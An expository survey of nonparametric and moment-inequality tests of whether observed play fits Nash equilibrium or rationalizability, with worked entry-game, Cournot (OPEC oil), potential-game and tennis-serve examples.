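# Testing whether observed play fits Nash equilibrium or rationalizability: nonparametric and moment-inequality methods

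## What it means to test play against Nash equilibrium or rationalizability

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. A solution concept is a rule that uses those payoffs to narrow down which combinations the players might choose. Nash equilibrium is the most widely used, and economists rely on it to estimate payoffs from observed choices and to predict the effects of policies. They have also developed ways to check whether observed play is consistent with Nash equilibrium or with a weaker concept, rationalizability, under which players reason carefully about one another but may hold mistaken beliefs.

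Such checks are difficult because an outside observer usually sees actions (markets entered, quantities produced, bids made) but not payoffs or beliefs. A nonparametric test assumes no particular functional form for payoffs or family of distributions for the hidden factors. Moment-inequality methods apply when theory gives only upper and lower bounds on what the observer wants to know.

### Equilibrium in a two-firm entry game

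Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a new market. A firm that enters alone takes in 8, and if both enter, each takes in 3. Entry costs 5. The table gives the resulting profits, firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1 enters** | 3, 0 | −2, −2 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others do or, if the player is unsure what they will do, the highest expected payoff given the player's beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. This game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning without randomization, and exactly one firm enters in each. It also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each firm enters with probability 0.6. Entering then yields 0.4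 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 on average, the same as staying out, so neither firm can gain by changing its probability of entry.

In the mixed equilibrium, both firms enter 36% of the time, so seeing two entrants once rules out pure-strategy Nash play but not Nash play in general. Over many markets with exactly these payoffs, both firms should enter in no more than about 36% of them, whichever equilibrium they play in each market. Economists use the term equilibrium selection for the unknown rule that determines which of several equilibria the firms play.

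Often each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. This private information is called the player's type, and the matching concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, define it as a set of functions from types to actions, one for each player, where each function is a best response to the others and everyone knows how opponents' types are distributed. Suppose costs in the entry game are private and spread evenly between 0 and 10. A firm that expects its rival to enter with probability p expects revenue of 8 − 5p and enters if its cost is lower. In equilibrium the expectation is correct, so p = (8 − 5p)/10, which gives p = 8/15, or about 53%.

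### Rationalizability and level-k rationality

Two papers in the July 1984 issue of *Econometrica* independently examined what follows from rationality alone. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, started from the fact that a player who moves without seeing the others' choices can only optimize against a belief about them. A rational player's belief must be coherent, but it need not be correct. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, likewise found that rationalizable profiles are not always Nash equilibria.

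In the entry table, firm 1 can justify entering by expecting firm 2 to stay out. It can justify that expectation by supposing that firm 2 expects firm 1 to enter, and so on. Firm 2 can reason the same way. If both do, both enter and each loses 2. Their reasoning is valid, but each guessed wrong about the other. A strategy is rationalizable if an endless chain of such beliefs supports it. Staying out is also rationalizable, so all four cells of the table are rationalizable outcomes, although only two are Nash equilibria in pure strategies.

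Such mismatched guesses are easy when a game has several equilibria, but they can also happen when it has only one. Bernheim gives a four-by-four game whose single Nash equilibrium has both players using their second strategy. He shows that a loop of conjectures also justifies each player's first and third strategies, so only the fourth strategies are not rationalizable. Every Nash strategy, however, is rationalizable.

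Stopping the reasoning after k rounds gives level-k rationality. A level-1 rational strategy is a best response to some belief about the others, and a level-2 rational strategy is a best response to some belief under which the others are level-1 rational. Suppose firm 1's cost were 2, so that it profits from entering whether or not firm 2 enters. At level 1, firm 2 might enter because it can believe that firm 1 will stay out. At level 2, firm 2 is certain that firm 1 will enter, so it stays out.

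When costs are private, the bounds narrow more gradually from round to round. Aguirregabiria (2008), in *Comment*, sets out the recursion for games of this type. Level 0 places no restriction on behaviour, and each later round uses the previous bounds on the rival's behaviour to bound the firm's own. In the example above, the probability of entry lies between 30% and 80% at level 1, between 40% and 65% at level 2, and between 47.5% and 60% at level 3. These bounds approach the equilibrium value of 53%, but Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, show that when such a game has several equilibria, the procedure ends in a range that contains them. They also distinguish this use of "level k" from the experimental literature on "level-k thinking", in which each player belongs to one of a few fixed behavioural types. Here level k means the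 whole set of behaviour that k rounds of reasoning permit.

The two concepts therefore differ in what they assume about beliefs, and *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) works out what players would have to know for their choices or beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium almost by definition. When players are unsure of each other's actions, the equilibrium is in their conjectures, the probabilities each assigns to the others' actions. For two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, rationality and conjecture. With three or more, the players must also share a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone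 knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and players can reach equilibrium by accident. But the conditions are demanding for two firms that have never met in a market before, and Aguirregabiria grants that assuming equilibrium may be unrealistic in some applications, so there is good reason to test it.

### What an observer can refute

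An observer who sees two firms enter a market, but knows nothing about their costs, learns very little about how they reason. Entry by both firms is a Nash equilibrium if, for example, each makes money even when sharing the market. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) notes that economists have no access to payoffs, so they must ask which behaviour some set of payoffs would explain. Data are called rationalizable if some payoffs allowed by the model make the observed play fit the solution concept. This is different from what it means for a strategy to be rationalizable.

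Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, notes that if the model allows any payoffs, every data set is consistent with Nash equilibrium, because players who do not care about their own action are always best-responding. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, reached a similar result for games with private information. If strategies are not dominated (no alternative does better whatever the others do), one can rescale the players' utilities, without changing how they rank outcomes, so that those strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium.

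An observer can refute a hypothesis about play only if some things change between observations while others stay fixed. Suppose a regulator bars firm 2 from a market and firm 1 stays out anyway. Later the regulator lifts the bar, and both firms enter. If firm 1's revenues and cost have not changed, and competition always lowers profit, then no payoffs make both episodes Nash equilibria, because firm 1 could not make a profit alone and so must lose money with a rival.

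*The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) gives a subtler case in which preferences are fixed and the available actions vary. Player 1 chooses between U and D, and player 2 chooses among L, M and R.

| Game | Open to player 1 | Open to player 2 | Observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U, D | L, M | D, L |
| 2 | U, D | M, R | U, R |
| 3 | U | L, M | U, M |
| 4 | D | M, R | D, M |

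Game 3 reveals that player 2 prefers M to L when player 1 plays U, and game 4 reveals that player 2 prefers M to R when player 1 plays D. If player 1 finds (U, M) at least as good as (D, M), then (U, M) is an equilibrium of game 1, yet the players did not choose it. If player 1 prefers (D, M), then (D, M) is an equilibrium of game 2, and they did not choose that either. Since one of these cases must hold, no preferences fit all four games.

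The contradiction depends on assuming that the observer sees every equilibrium of each game as chosen. Without that assumption, all four observed choices can be equilibria. For example, player 2 can rank R above M above L when player 1 plays U, and L above M above R when player 1 plays D, while player 1 prefers D against L and U against R. Carvajal requires only that observed play be *an* equilibrium, and has to restrict preferences in another way to get any test at all.

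How an observer can test play depends on what they know about payoffs. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the payoffs and can compare play with the prediction directly. Outside the laboratory, the same firms may meet repeatedly, and the observer can treat their payoffs as unknown but fixed while demand, rivals or the available actions change. Galambos and Carvajal both take this approach. Their tests don't need statistics, because a contradiction in a finite record of play is enough for rejection.

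A cross-section of markets is harder to test because each market has its own unrecorded costs. The observer then treats payoffs as draws from an unknown distribution and assumes that this distribution stays the same as some covariate (an observed characteristic) varies. Suppose firm 1 earns more in markets closer to its headquarters, and distance from the headquarters is unrelated to the hidden part of either firm's costs. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a market is empty only if neither firm could profit there alone, so the share of empty markets cannot be higher close to firm 1's headquarters. If it is higher, the data are inconsistent with pure-strategy Nash play under any distribution of costs. Rationalizability does not rule this pattern out, since two firms that each expect the other to enter may both stay out of a market that either could have served alone at a profit. Lazzati,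 Quah and Shirai (2025), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games with monotone best responses*, test pure-strategy Nash play with minimal assumptions about unobserved differences and none about equilibrium selection. They do require best responses to be monotone, as when more aggressive play by rivals always pushes a firm's best action in the same direction.

### Identified sets, sharpness and moment inequalities

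Even when data do not refute a solution concept, they seldom determine the payoffs exactly. One reason, explained in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), is that when a model predicts a set of outcomes without specifying which will occur, the data narrow its parameters only to a range.

In the earlier entry game, a firm earns revenue of 8 if it enters alone and 3 if both firms enter. An observer who knows these revenues wants to learn the average cost, θ. The observer also knows that costs lie between 0 and 10 and that the firms know each other's costs. Each firm's choice restricts its cost to an interval. In the table, both firms enter 30% of the markets, only one enters 60%, and 10% stay empty.

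| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Share of firms | Cost under pure-strategy Nash | Cost under rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Enters | 30% | 0 to 3 | 0 to 8 |
| Enters | Stays out | 30% | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Stays out | Enters | 30% | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 10% | 8 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| **Average** | | | **1.7 to 7.3** | **1.2 to 8.8** |

If L and U are the lower and upper ends of a firm's interval, then E[L − θ] ≤ 0 and E[θ − U] ≤ 0, where E is the average over the population. These are called moment inequalities because each restricts an expected value, computed from the data and the parameter, to one side of zero. The identified set contains every value of θ that could have generated the population distribution of the data under the stated assumptions. Under pure-strategy Nash play it runs from 1.7 to 7.3, and under rationalizability it is wider.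 A mean with interval data is the first of the canonical examples in *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (2016).

Both ranges are sharp, meaning that they use every restriction the model implies and can't be narrowed without a new assumption. In the terms of *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026), the check is whether a single completion of the hidden data reproduces the observed distribution and satisfies all the restrictions. Setting every firm's cost at the bottom of its Nash interval gives an average of 1.7, and setting every cost at the top gives 7.3. An observer who forgot that a firm that stays out of an empty market must have a cost of at least 8, and used 3 instead, would get a range of 1.2 to 7.3. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) calls such a larger set valid but not sharp, because it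 contains the truth but also values that the data could have excluded.

Suppose an audit finds that the average cost is 8. Costs consistent with pure-strategy Nash play cannot average that much, so adding the audit result leaves the identified set empty, and that hypothesis fails. Rationalizability is still consistent with an average of 8, but at 9 both hypotheses would fail. In a real sample, the observer only estimates the shares in the table, so a test has to allow for sampling error before concluding that a set is empty.

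### How to read a rejection and a pass

The audit refuted Nash equilibrium only in combination with the revenue figures, the absence of randomization and the accuracy of the audit itself. The last three are maintained assumptions, which the observer tests jointly with the solution concept, intentionally or not. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and it affects every test in this field.

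In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. Under standard conditions, bidders with higher valuations bid more in equilibrium, and Hsu and colleagues test for that pattern. If it fails, they write, the false assumption may be that valuations are independent, that bidders are symmetric, that each valuation is private, or that bidders play an equilibrium. Even an observer who is sure of the first three has to decide whether bidders made mistakes, held biased beliefs or colluded, and collusion is hardly irrational. Carvajal, following the philosopher Karl Popper, asks whether a failed test has a "reasonable excuse" that can itself be tested. In Galambos's four games, an obvious excuse is that the missing equilibrium may never have happened to be played.

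Passing a test can be even weaker evidence of Nash play. Carvajal studies players who choose from intervals, such as a range of quantities, and whose preferences always give them a unique best response. Data can refute Nash play in this setting, but the restrictions it implies are so weak that a researcher should expect the data to pass before looking at them. Nash play implies no other restrictions here, so a stronger test would need further assumptions. The same kind of data can never rule out that the players were cooperating.

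Passing the test also does not rule out that some other behaviour produced the data. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, distinguish between showing that a concept *could have* generated the data and showing that it did. In their example, cautious firms in an entry game stay out whenever more than one outcome is rationalizable. This behaviour is rationalizable but not Nash. It can produce exactly the same frequencies as pure-strategy Nash play in which the more profitable firm enters, provided competition reduces profits less in the Nash version.

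For example, suppose the hidden costs are independent standard normal draws, and a rival's presence reduces profit by 0.84 under the cautious rule or by 0.36 under Nash play. Both models then put two firms in 25% of markets, one firm in 62% and none in 13%. Suppose a government then offers firm 1 a subsidy of 0.5 for entering markets that firm 2 does not enter. Under Nash play, the share of unserved markets falls from 13% to about 7%. Under the cautious rule, it rises to about 14%, because the subsidy creates more markets in which each firm stays out because the other might enter.

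Kashaev and Salcedo also give conditions under which data can separate the two. The observer needs a covariate for each firm that ranges over all values, such as the logarithm of its distance to the market. Each covariate must affect play only through that firm's own profitability, and the covariates must shift the distribution of payoffs enough to reveal how firms behave at each level of hidden cost. Few data sets come close to meeting these conditions. Without them, a pass shows only that the data do not refute Nash equilibrium together with the assumptions tested alongside it.

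## Tests on a finite record of play, from abstract games to the Cournot model

Tests on a finite record of play grew out of a question about consumers. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat asked when a list of prices and purchases could have come from someone who maximizes a fixed utility function within a budget. Suppose a consumer would always like more of something. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, the consumer buys one apple and two pears for 5. Two apples and one pear would have cost only 4, so the consumer must prefer the first bundle. The prices then swap, and the consumer buys two apples and one pear for 5, although the first bundle would now cost only 4. No fixed preferences explain both purchases. Economists call this way of inferring preferences from choices revealed preference.

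Afriat's theorem extends the check to records of any length. Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, state it as follows. Let pₜ be the prices at date t and xₜ the purchases. The record is consistent with utility maximization if and only if there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of dates s and t,

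uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the consumer's utility at date t and λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money. In the fruit example, the other bundle is cheaper by 1 at each date, so the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. These cannot both hold when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. The theorem replaces an unknown utility function with a finite list of unknown numbers, and a computer can check whether suitable numbers exist.

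### Games with varying action sets

In a game, how a player ranks their actions can depend on what the others do. An observer therefore learns about a player's preferences only by comparing outcomes that differ in that player's action alone. Galambos credits Yanovskaya (1980) and Sprumont (2000) with working out the conditions that joint choices must satisfy if they are pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In Sprumont's setting, preferences stay fixed while the actions available to each player vary, and the observer sees which outcomes the players choose from every possible combination of action sets.

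Sprumont's two conditions, as Carvajal summarizes them, are together necessary and sufficient for observed play to fit Nash equilibrium. Under the contraction condition, with some qualification, if players choose an outcome in a large game, they must also choose it in any smaller game that contains it, because removing alternatives cannot give anyone a new reason to deviate. Under the expansion condition, if players choose an outcome in two games, they must also choose it in the smallest game that contains both, because each player has already rejected every alternative available there. Testing these conditions takes a lot of data, since even two players with three actions each give 49 games to observe.

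Ray and Zhou (2001) studied games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. They assume an observer who knows the outcome of every smaller game made by pruning branches from the game tree. By Carvajal's account, these outcomes fit subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which play is an equilibrium from every point in the tree onwards, exactly when three conditions hold. Each player's revealed preferences must contain no cycles. The outcome of a game must also be the outcome when play starts further along the path that leads to it. Finally, a player on that path must pick the observed outcome in a direct choice between it and whatever would have followed if that player had deviated.

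Galambos needs fewer observations. He assumes that the observer of each game also sees what each player would choose if everyone else's action were fixed. The test is then close to the one for consumers. It requires the players to choose an outcome if each of them has revealed, directly or through a chain of choices, that they prefer it to everything they could reach by deviating. A computer can check this condition quickly. Without the extra observations, the condition is no longer sufficient, since the four games described earlier satisfy it even though no preferences can explain the choices in them.

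The general problem is harder because the observer also has to explain why players did not choose the other outcomes. Suppose two players have three actions each, and the observer sees a single equilibrium. Four outcomes differ from it in both players' actions. At each of these, at least one player must have wanted to deviate, and there are four possible deviations. One game therefore leaves 4⁴ = 256 combinations of explanations, and whichever one the observer picks has to fit with the explanations for every other game. Galambos proves that the problem is NP-complete even with two players, so computer scientists regard it as intractable in the worst case. He argues that this also rules out a general condition as simple as the one for consumers.

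Carvajal's test for continuous actions is easy to compute but weak, because it allows a player's best action to depend in almost any way on what the others do. It can therefore compare two observations only if the other players acted identically in both. For example, if player 2 chooses 3 on two occasions, and player 1 picks 4 from the range 0 to 10 and then 6 from the range 2 to 8, player 1's choices contradict each other because both actions were available both times. If player 2 had chosen 3.01 on the second occasion, there would be no contradiction. When two players choose at random from intervals, the probability of an exact repetition is zero, so even random play passes.

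Carvajal suggests strengthening the test by assuming either that players care only about the total of the others' actions, or that one player's higher action makes the others want to raise or lower theirs. The second assumption is related to the revealed monotonicity axiom for entry decisions. When firms compete on quantity, the first assumption follows from economic theory, which also specifies much of the payoff function.

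### The Cournot test

In the Cournot model, firms sell an identical product, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. In *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) developed a test that uses only the market price and each firm's output at a number of dates. They assume that each firm's cost function stays fixed and that demand changes between dates. The demand curve can take any shape that does not slope upwards, and the test requires no information about what shifts it.

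Let P be the price, Q total output, qᵢ the output of firm i and cᵢ its marginal cost, the cost of producing slightly more. If firm i sells one more unit, it receives the price but also lowers the price of the units it already sells. Writing P′(Q) for the slope of the demand curve, which is zero or negative, the firm's output maximizes its profit only if

P + qᵢP′(Q) = cᵢ, and therefore (P − cᵢ)/qᵢ = −P′(Q).

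The observer does not know the slope of the demand curve, but it is the same for all firms. The ratio (P − cᵢ)/qᵢ must therefore be the same for every firm at a given date, and it cannot be negative. Carvajal and colleagues call this the common ratio property.

A second condition links a firm's marginal costs at different dates. If cost functions are convex, meaning that marginal cost never falls as output rises, then a firm's marginal cost must be at least as high at a date when it produces more as at a date when it produces less.

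Both conditions are linear in the unknown marginal costs, because the prices and outputs are known numbers. A linear program, which standard software solves quickly, can therefore check whether suitable marginal costs exist. Carvajal and colleagues prove that the data fit the Cournot model with convex costs if and only if the program has a solution. A solution is enough because it gives demand and cost curves under which each firm's observed output maximizes its profit. The demand curve at each date is a straight line through the observed price and total output, with the common ratio as its downward slope. Each firm's marginal cost curve is a rising curve through the marginal costs in the solution.

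Consider two firms at two dates.

| | Price | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date 1** | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| **Date 2** | 4 | 60 | 110 |

At date 1, the common ratio property requires (10 − c₁)/50 = (10 − c₂)/100. Firm 2's marginal cost, c₂, cannot be negative, so the right-hand side is at most 0.1, and firm 1's marginal cost, c₁, must be at least 5. At date 2, firm 1's marginal cost cannot exceed the price of 4. But its output has risen from 50 to 60, and with convex costs, marginal cost cannot fall as output rises. So no convex cost functions and demand curves make both dates Cournot equilibria.

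The last ten units cost firm 1 at least 50 to produce and brought in at most 40, so it would have done better by keeping output at 50. If the dates were reversed, both firms would be cutting output and the price would rise from 4 to 10, which would look like collusion. A regulator could use the test to check whether ordinary Cournot competition might explain the change before investigating further.

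If the price at date 2 had been 6 instead of 4, the data would have passed the test. In that case, the linear program also gives the identified set for marginal costs. Each number in the table is the lowest or highest marginal cost that fits the data.

| | Firm 1's marginal cost | Firm 2's marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Date 1** | 5 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| **Date 2, price 6** | 5 to 6 | 4.2 to 6 |

Carvajal and colleagues show that the marginal costs can all equal their lower bounds at once, or all equal their upper bounds. They find the upper bounds by setting each marginal cost equal to the price and then lowering these values in turn to satisfy the two conditions. With T dates, this takes at most T rounds, and the data fail the test if any value becomes negative.

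The test also works when the observer sees only some of the firms. If all the firms are playing a Cournot equilibrium, any group of them is also playing one against the demand the others leave. By contrast, when purchases of some goods are missing, any data would pass Afriat's test without further assumptions.

### The market for crude oil

Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly oil production from January 1973 to April 2009 in 19 countries, 12 of which belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). They treated each country as a firm and tested groups of countries over periods of three, six and twelve months. Of the 28,644 data sets for pairs of OPEC members over three months, 8,138 failed the test.

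| Share of data sets that failed | 2 countries | 3 countries | 6 countries | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPEC, 3 months** | 28% | 54% | 89% | 100% |
| **OPEC, 6 months** | 65% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| **OPEC, 12 months** | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| **Non-OPEC, 3 months** | 44% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| **Non-OPEC, 6 months** | 83% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| **Non-OPEC, 12 months** | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

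The rates have to rise with the number of countries and months, because if a large data set passes, so does every part of it. Data sets that cover short periods are also less likely to fail merely because costs have changed. Deb and Fenske (2009), in *A Nonparametric Test of Strategic Behavior in the Cournot Model*, had already rejected Cournot behaviour in the oil market with a version of the test for firms that make several products.

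The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. Carvajal and colleagues do not simulate power against particular kinds of behaviour. They cite the failures in very small data sets as evidence that such a permissive test can still reject real data. This answers the worry from the abstract results that almost any data would pass, but it does not show how often the test would detect a cartel, for example. The rates in the table are not error probabilities, because the periods overlap and one unusual month can cause many failures.

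The failures are not direct evidence that OPEC acts as a cartel. In the smaller groups, producers outside OPEC fail more often than its members, which suggests that something other than OPEC's coordination is at least partly responsible. Collusion is also compatible with any data of this kind. If every firm had the same very low, constant marginal cost, it would not matter how a cartel divided production among its members, and some demand curve would make the observed total output the most profitable.

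The test can detect differences in market power between firms. Economists often describe market power with a conduct parameter, which measures how much a firm acts as though total output will change when it changes its own. The parameter is 0 for a firm that takes the price as given, 1 for a Cournot competitor and higher for a less competitive firm. Multiplying every firm's parameter by the same number preserves the common ratio property, so data that pass the test are consistent with any shared level of market power. If the data fail, no shared level can explain them, provided each firm's cost function is convex and stays the same across observations. Measuring the level requires some information about demand, such as a limit on how steep it is.

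The common ratio property also requires each firm to anticipate correctly what the others will produce. In the worked example, if firm 1 had expected firm 2 to produce much less than 110 at date 2, it would have expected a price above 4 and might have chosen 60 units even at a marginal cost of 5. The property can therefore fail because of mistaken beliefs, even if every firm maximizes its expected profit. *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021) assumes instead that oil producers have correct beliefs about one another's private costs and that demand is linear. These assumptions make it possible to estimate the role of private information, but equilibrium is then assumed, so the data cannot refute it.

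### Relaxing the assumptions about costs

Carvajal and colleagues prove that without convex costs, when marginal cost can rise and fall freely, the Cournot test cannot reject any data set in which no firm repeats an output level. In the worked example, firm 1's marginal cost could be 5 at exactly 50 units and drop to 3 just above that, which would make expanding to 60 profitable at a price of 4.

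Carvajal and Quah (2009), in *A Nonparametric Analysis of the Cournot Model*, show that if the observer sees each firm's total cost but assumes nothing about the shape of the cost curve, the test can detect only firms that produce too much. A firm fails if it would have earned more by cutting back to an output seen at another date, even at the current price. The observer cannot show that a firm produced too little, because the price might have collapsed if it had produced more. Colluding firms therefore pass, since they hold output down.

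An assumption weaker than convexity can restore some of the test's power. In an earlier version of their paper, Carvajal and colleagues require the average marginal cost between two neighbouring observed outputs to be at least the midpoint of the marginal costs at those outputs. They call such cost functions "convincing" because they exclude sudden dips between observed outputs. In the worked example, firm 1's marginal cost is at least 5 at 50 units and, by the common ratio property, at least 1.8 at 60. The ten extra units must then cost at least 3.4 each on average. This is less than the price of 4, so the contradiction disappears, but it would return at a price of 3. With oil data, the results under this assumption were more mixed than with convex costs, although some data sets still failed.

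Similarly, if each firm's costs can change in any way between dates, the data cannot refute the Cournot model. If the observer can see what changes costs, such as the price of an input, the test can still require a firm's marginal cost to be higher whenever both its output and the input price are higher.

The model can still be tested when there are unobserved changes, if they affect all firms alike. Suppose firm 1 produces 20 units and firm 2 produces 15, and later they produce 15 and 16. When demand slopes strictly downwards, the common ratio property implies that the larger firm has the lower marginal cost, so at the first date firm 1 has a lower marginal cost at 20 units than firm 2 has at 15. Firm 1's marginal cost is no higher at 15 units than at 20, and firm 2's is no lower at 16 than at 15, so firm 1 should still have the lower marginal cost at the second date. But firm 1 now produces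 less than firm 2, so the common ratio property implies that it has the higher marginal cost, which is a contradiction.

Carvajal and colleagues prove that this contradiction remains under any common change in costs that is convex in output. The test then checks for such cycles using only outputs, not prices. The earlier worked example would pass, since a fall in a shared input cost could explain why both firms expanded while the price fell. The test failures for oil in the table come from the version that assumes cost functions stay the same, so they do not rule out a Cournot equilibrium with changing costs. Using short periods gives some protection against gradual cost changes, but not against a sudden one, such as when a war disrupts production in one country.

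### Errors in the data

A test that rejects after a single contradiction is vulnerable to errors in the data. Suppose firm 1 in the worked example had reported an output of 50.1 at date 2 instead of 60. The test would still reject, because the firm's output would still have risen. But if its true output were 49.9, the two dates would be consistent with Cournot equilibrium, and an error of 0.4% in one figure would have caused a false rejection.

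*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) shows that measurement error can lead economists to reject utility maximization too often. It proposes a statistical test that requires the true purchases, but not the recorded ones, to satisfy the revealed-preference conditions. The test assumes that the errors average out in a specified way, but it does not assume a particular distribution for them. In survey data on single-person households, the test supports utility maximization with consistent plans over time, which an earlier test that did not allow for errors had rejected.

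Martinez (2022), in *Cournot rationalizability and measurement error*, adapted the method to the oil market, where errors might come from compiling production figures or from mistakes in coordination. The true outputs must satisfy the common ratio property, and marginal costs must rise with output. Recorded outputs can differ from the true ones, provided the errors, valued at market prices, average zero. These assumptions turn the Cournot hypothesis into moment conditions with unobserved variables. A simulation method searches for a distribution of errors and marginal costs that satisfies them.

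Martinez used the same sources as Carvajal and colleagues but, unlike them, did not reject the Cournot model. He tested three groups of producers over the whole period from 1973 to 2008 and over four shorter periods, and all 15 p-values were above 0.998. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the model as the one observed, if the model is true, so small values count against it.

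Such uniformly high values show that the model fits easily once it allows for errors, but they do not show that oil producers play a Cournot equilibrium. The errors only have to average zero in value, so individual errors can be large. Martinez lists simulations to check "if test has any bite" as work still to do. Without them, it is unclear whether the original failures were false alarms or the new test would pass almost any data. Limiting the size of the errors, based on how agencies compile and revise oil statistics, would help to distinguish the two.

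### Potential games with noisy actions

Assumptions about payoffs can also make equilibrium testable outside the Cournot model. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, rises whenever a player gains by changing their own action. Drivers choosing between congested roads are a standard example. If the potential is smooth and concave, so it has no separate peaks, the players are in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exactly when their joint actions maximize it. An observer can therefore test for equilibrium by checking whether the group's choices could maximize a single function, much as Afriat did for one consumer.

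Gharehshiran and colleagues build on earlier work by Deb, who found that most data sets satisfy the restrictions of Nash equilibrium alone and that assuming a concave potential makes them stronger. Suppose each player i chooses xₜⁱ at date t, subject to a budget at prices pₜ. The data pass if there are numbers vₜ and positive weights λₜⁱ such that, for all dates s and t,

vₛ ≤ vₜ + Σᵢ λₜⁱ pₜ · (xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ).

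This is Afriat's inequality with the potential in place of utility and a sum over the players.

When the observer records actions with noise, Gharehshiran and colleagues calculate how far they must relax the inequalities for the data to pass. They compare this amount with the largest discrepancy that noise alone could produce. If the true actions fit the model, the amount can never exceed that discrepancy, so the observer can set the probability of a false rejection at, say, 5%. The test still assumes no functional form for payoffs, but the observer has to know the distribution of the noise.

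Gharehshiran and colleagues applied the method to electricity use in ten zones of Ontario over 79 days from January 2014, with one average price for each half of the day. No zone passed Afriat's test when tested alone. Noise could plausibly explain the failures of six zones, but the failures of the other four, including Toronto, would have required too much noise. When they tested all ten together as players in a concave potential game, the data passed without any allowance for noise.

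They conclude that the zones' behaviour is consistent with a potential game. But the joint test is also easier to pass in one respect, because it gives each zone a separate weight on each day. One zone's consumption can therefore offset a pattern in another's that no fixed preferences could explain. One version of their theorem also requires each zone's data to pass Afriat's test separately. These data do not, so only the inequalities support the conclusion.

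A simulation with three players and 20 dates gives some idea of the power of the noisy version. Gharehshiran and colleagues adjusted the prices to make random behaviour as easy to detect as possible, but players who chose at random still passed about 30% of the time. They give no such figure for Ontario, where a pass is hard to interpret without knowing how often ten zones with unrelated demand would also pass.

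## Games with known payoffs: laboratory experiments and professional sport

The tests on oil producers and electricity zones look for payoffs that could explain what the players did. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the payoffs and, in auctions, assigns each bidder a valuation, but still has to assume that subjects care only about their own earnings. In professional sport, the observer does not know the full payoff table but does know that each player wants to win the point, and sees who wins it. That is enough to test equilibrium in games where players have to be unpredictable.

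### What equilibrium predicts when players randomize

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, model each point in a tennis match as a small game. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which side to cover. Their example gives the server's probability of winning the point for each combination of choices.

| | Receiver covers left | Receiver covers right |
|---|---|---|
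| **Server aims left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Server aims right** | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver covers the left with probability q, the server wins with probability 0.79 − 0.21q by aiming left and 0.49 + 0.24q by aiming right. If aiming left were better, the server would always aim left and the receiver would always cover the left, which would make aiming right better. The same argument applies in reverse if aiming right is better. The two probabilities must therefore be equal in equilibrium, so q = 2/3 and the server has a 65% chance of winning either way. The same reasoning applied to the receiver's choice shows that the server aims left 8/15 of the time.

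An observer of a real match does not know the four numbers in the table and cannot see which side the receiver guessed. But whatever the numbers are, equilibrium implies that the server wins equally often on both sides. The receiver's guessing makes the two win rates equal, so comparing them tests whether the receiver guesses each side as often as equilibrium requires.

The second prediction is that each serve is independent of earlier ones. If a server tended to alternate sides, the receiver could anticipate the next serve and cover that side. This prediction assumes that earlier serves do not affect how well the next one works. Under that assumption, Walker and Wooders showed in related work that equilibrium in a whole match requires playing each point as if it were the only one.

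### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Laboratory subjects tend to fail both tests. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, 25 pairs of people each played a card game 105 times. In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time. Walker and Wooders reanalysed the data and, at the 5% level, rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 players and independence for 15. Chance alone would produce two or three rejections in each test.

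They then recorded 3,026 first serves from videotapes of ten matches between top male players, mostly finals of major tournaments. Each match contains four separate "point games", because the odds depend on who is serving and from which side of the court. Only one of the 40 point games failed the test of equal win rates at the 5% level, against two expected by chance. In that game, Pete Sampras won 61% of points when serving to Andre Agassi's left and 85% when serving to his right. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.85.

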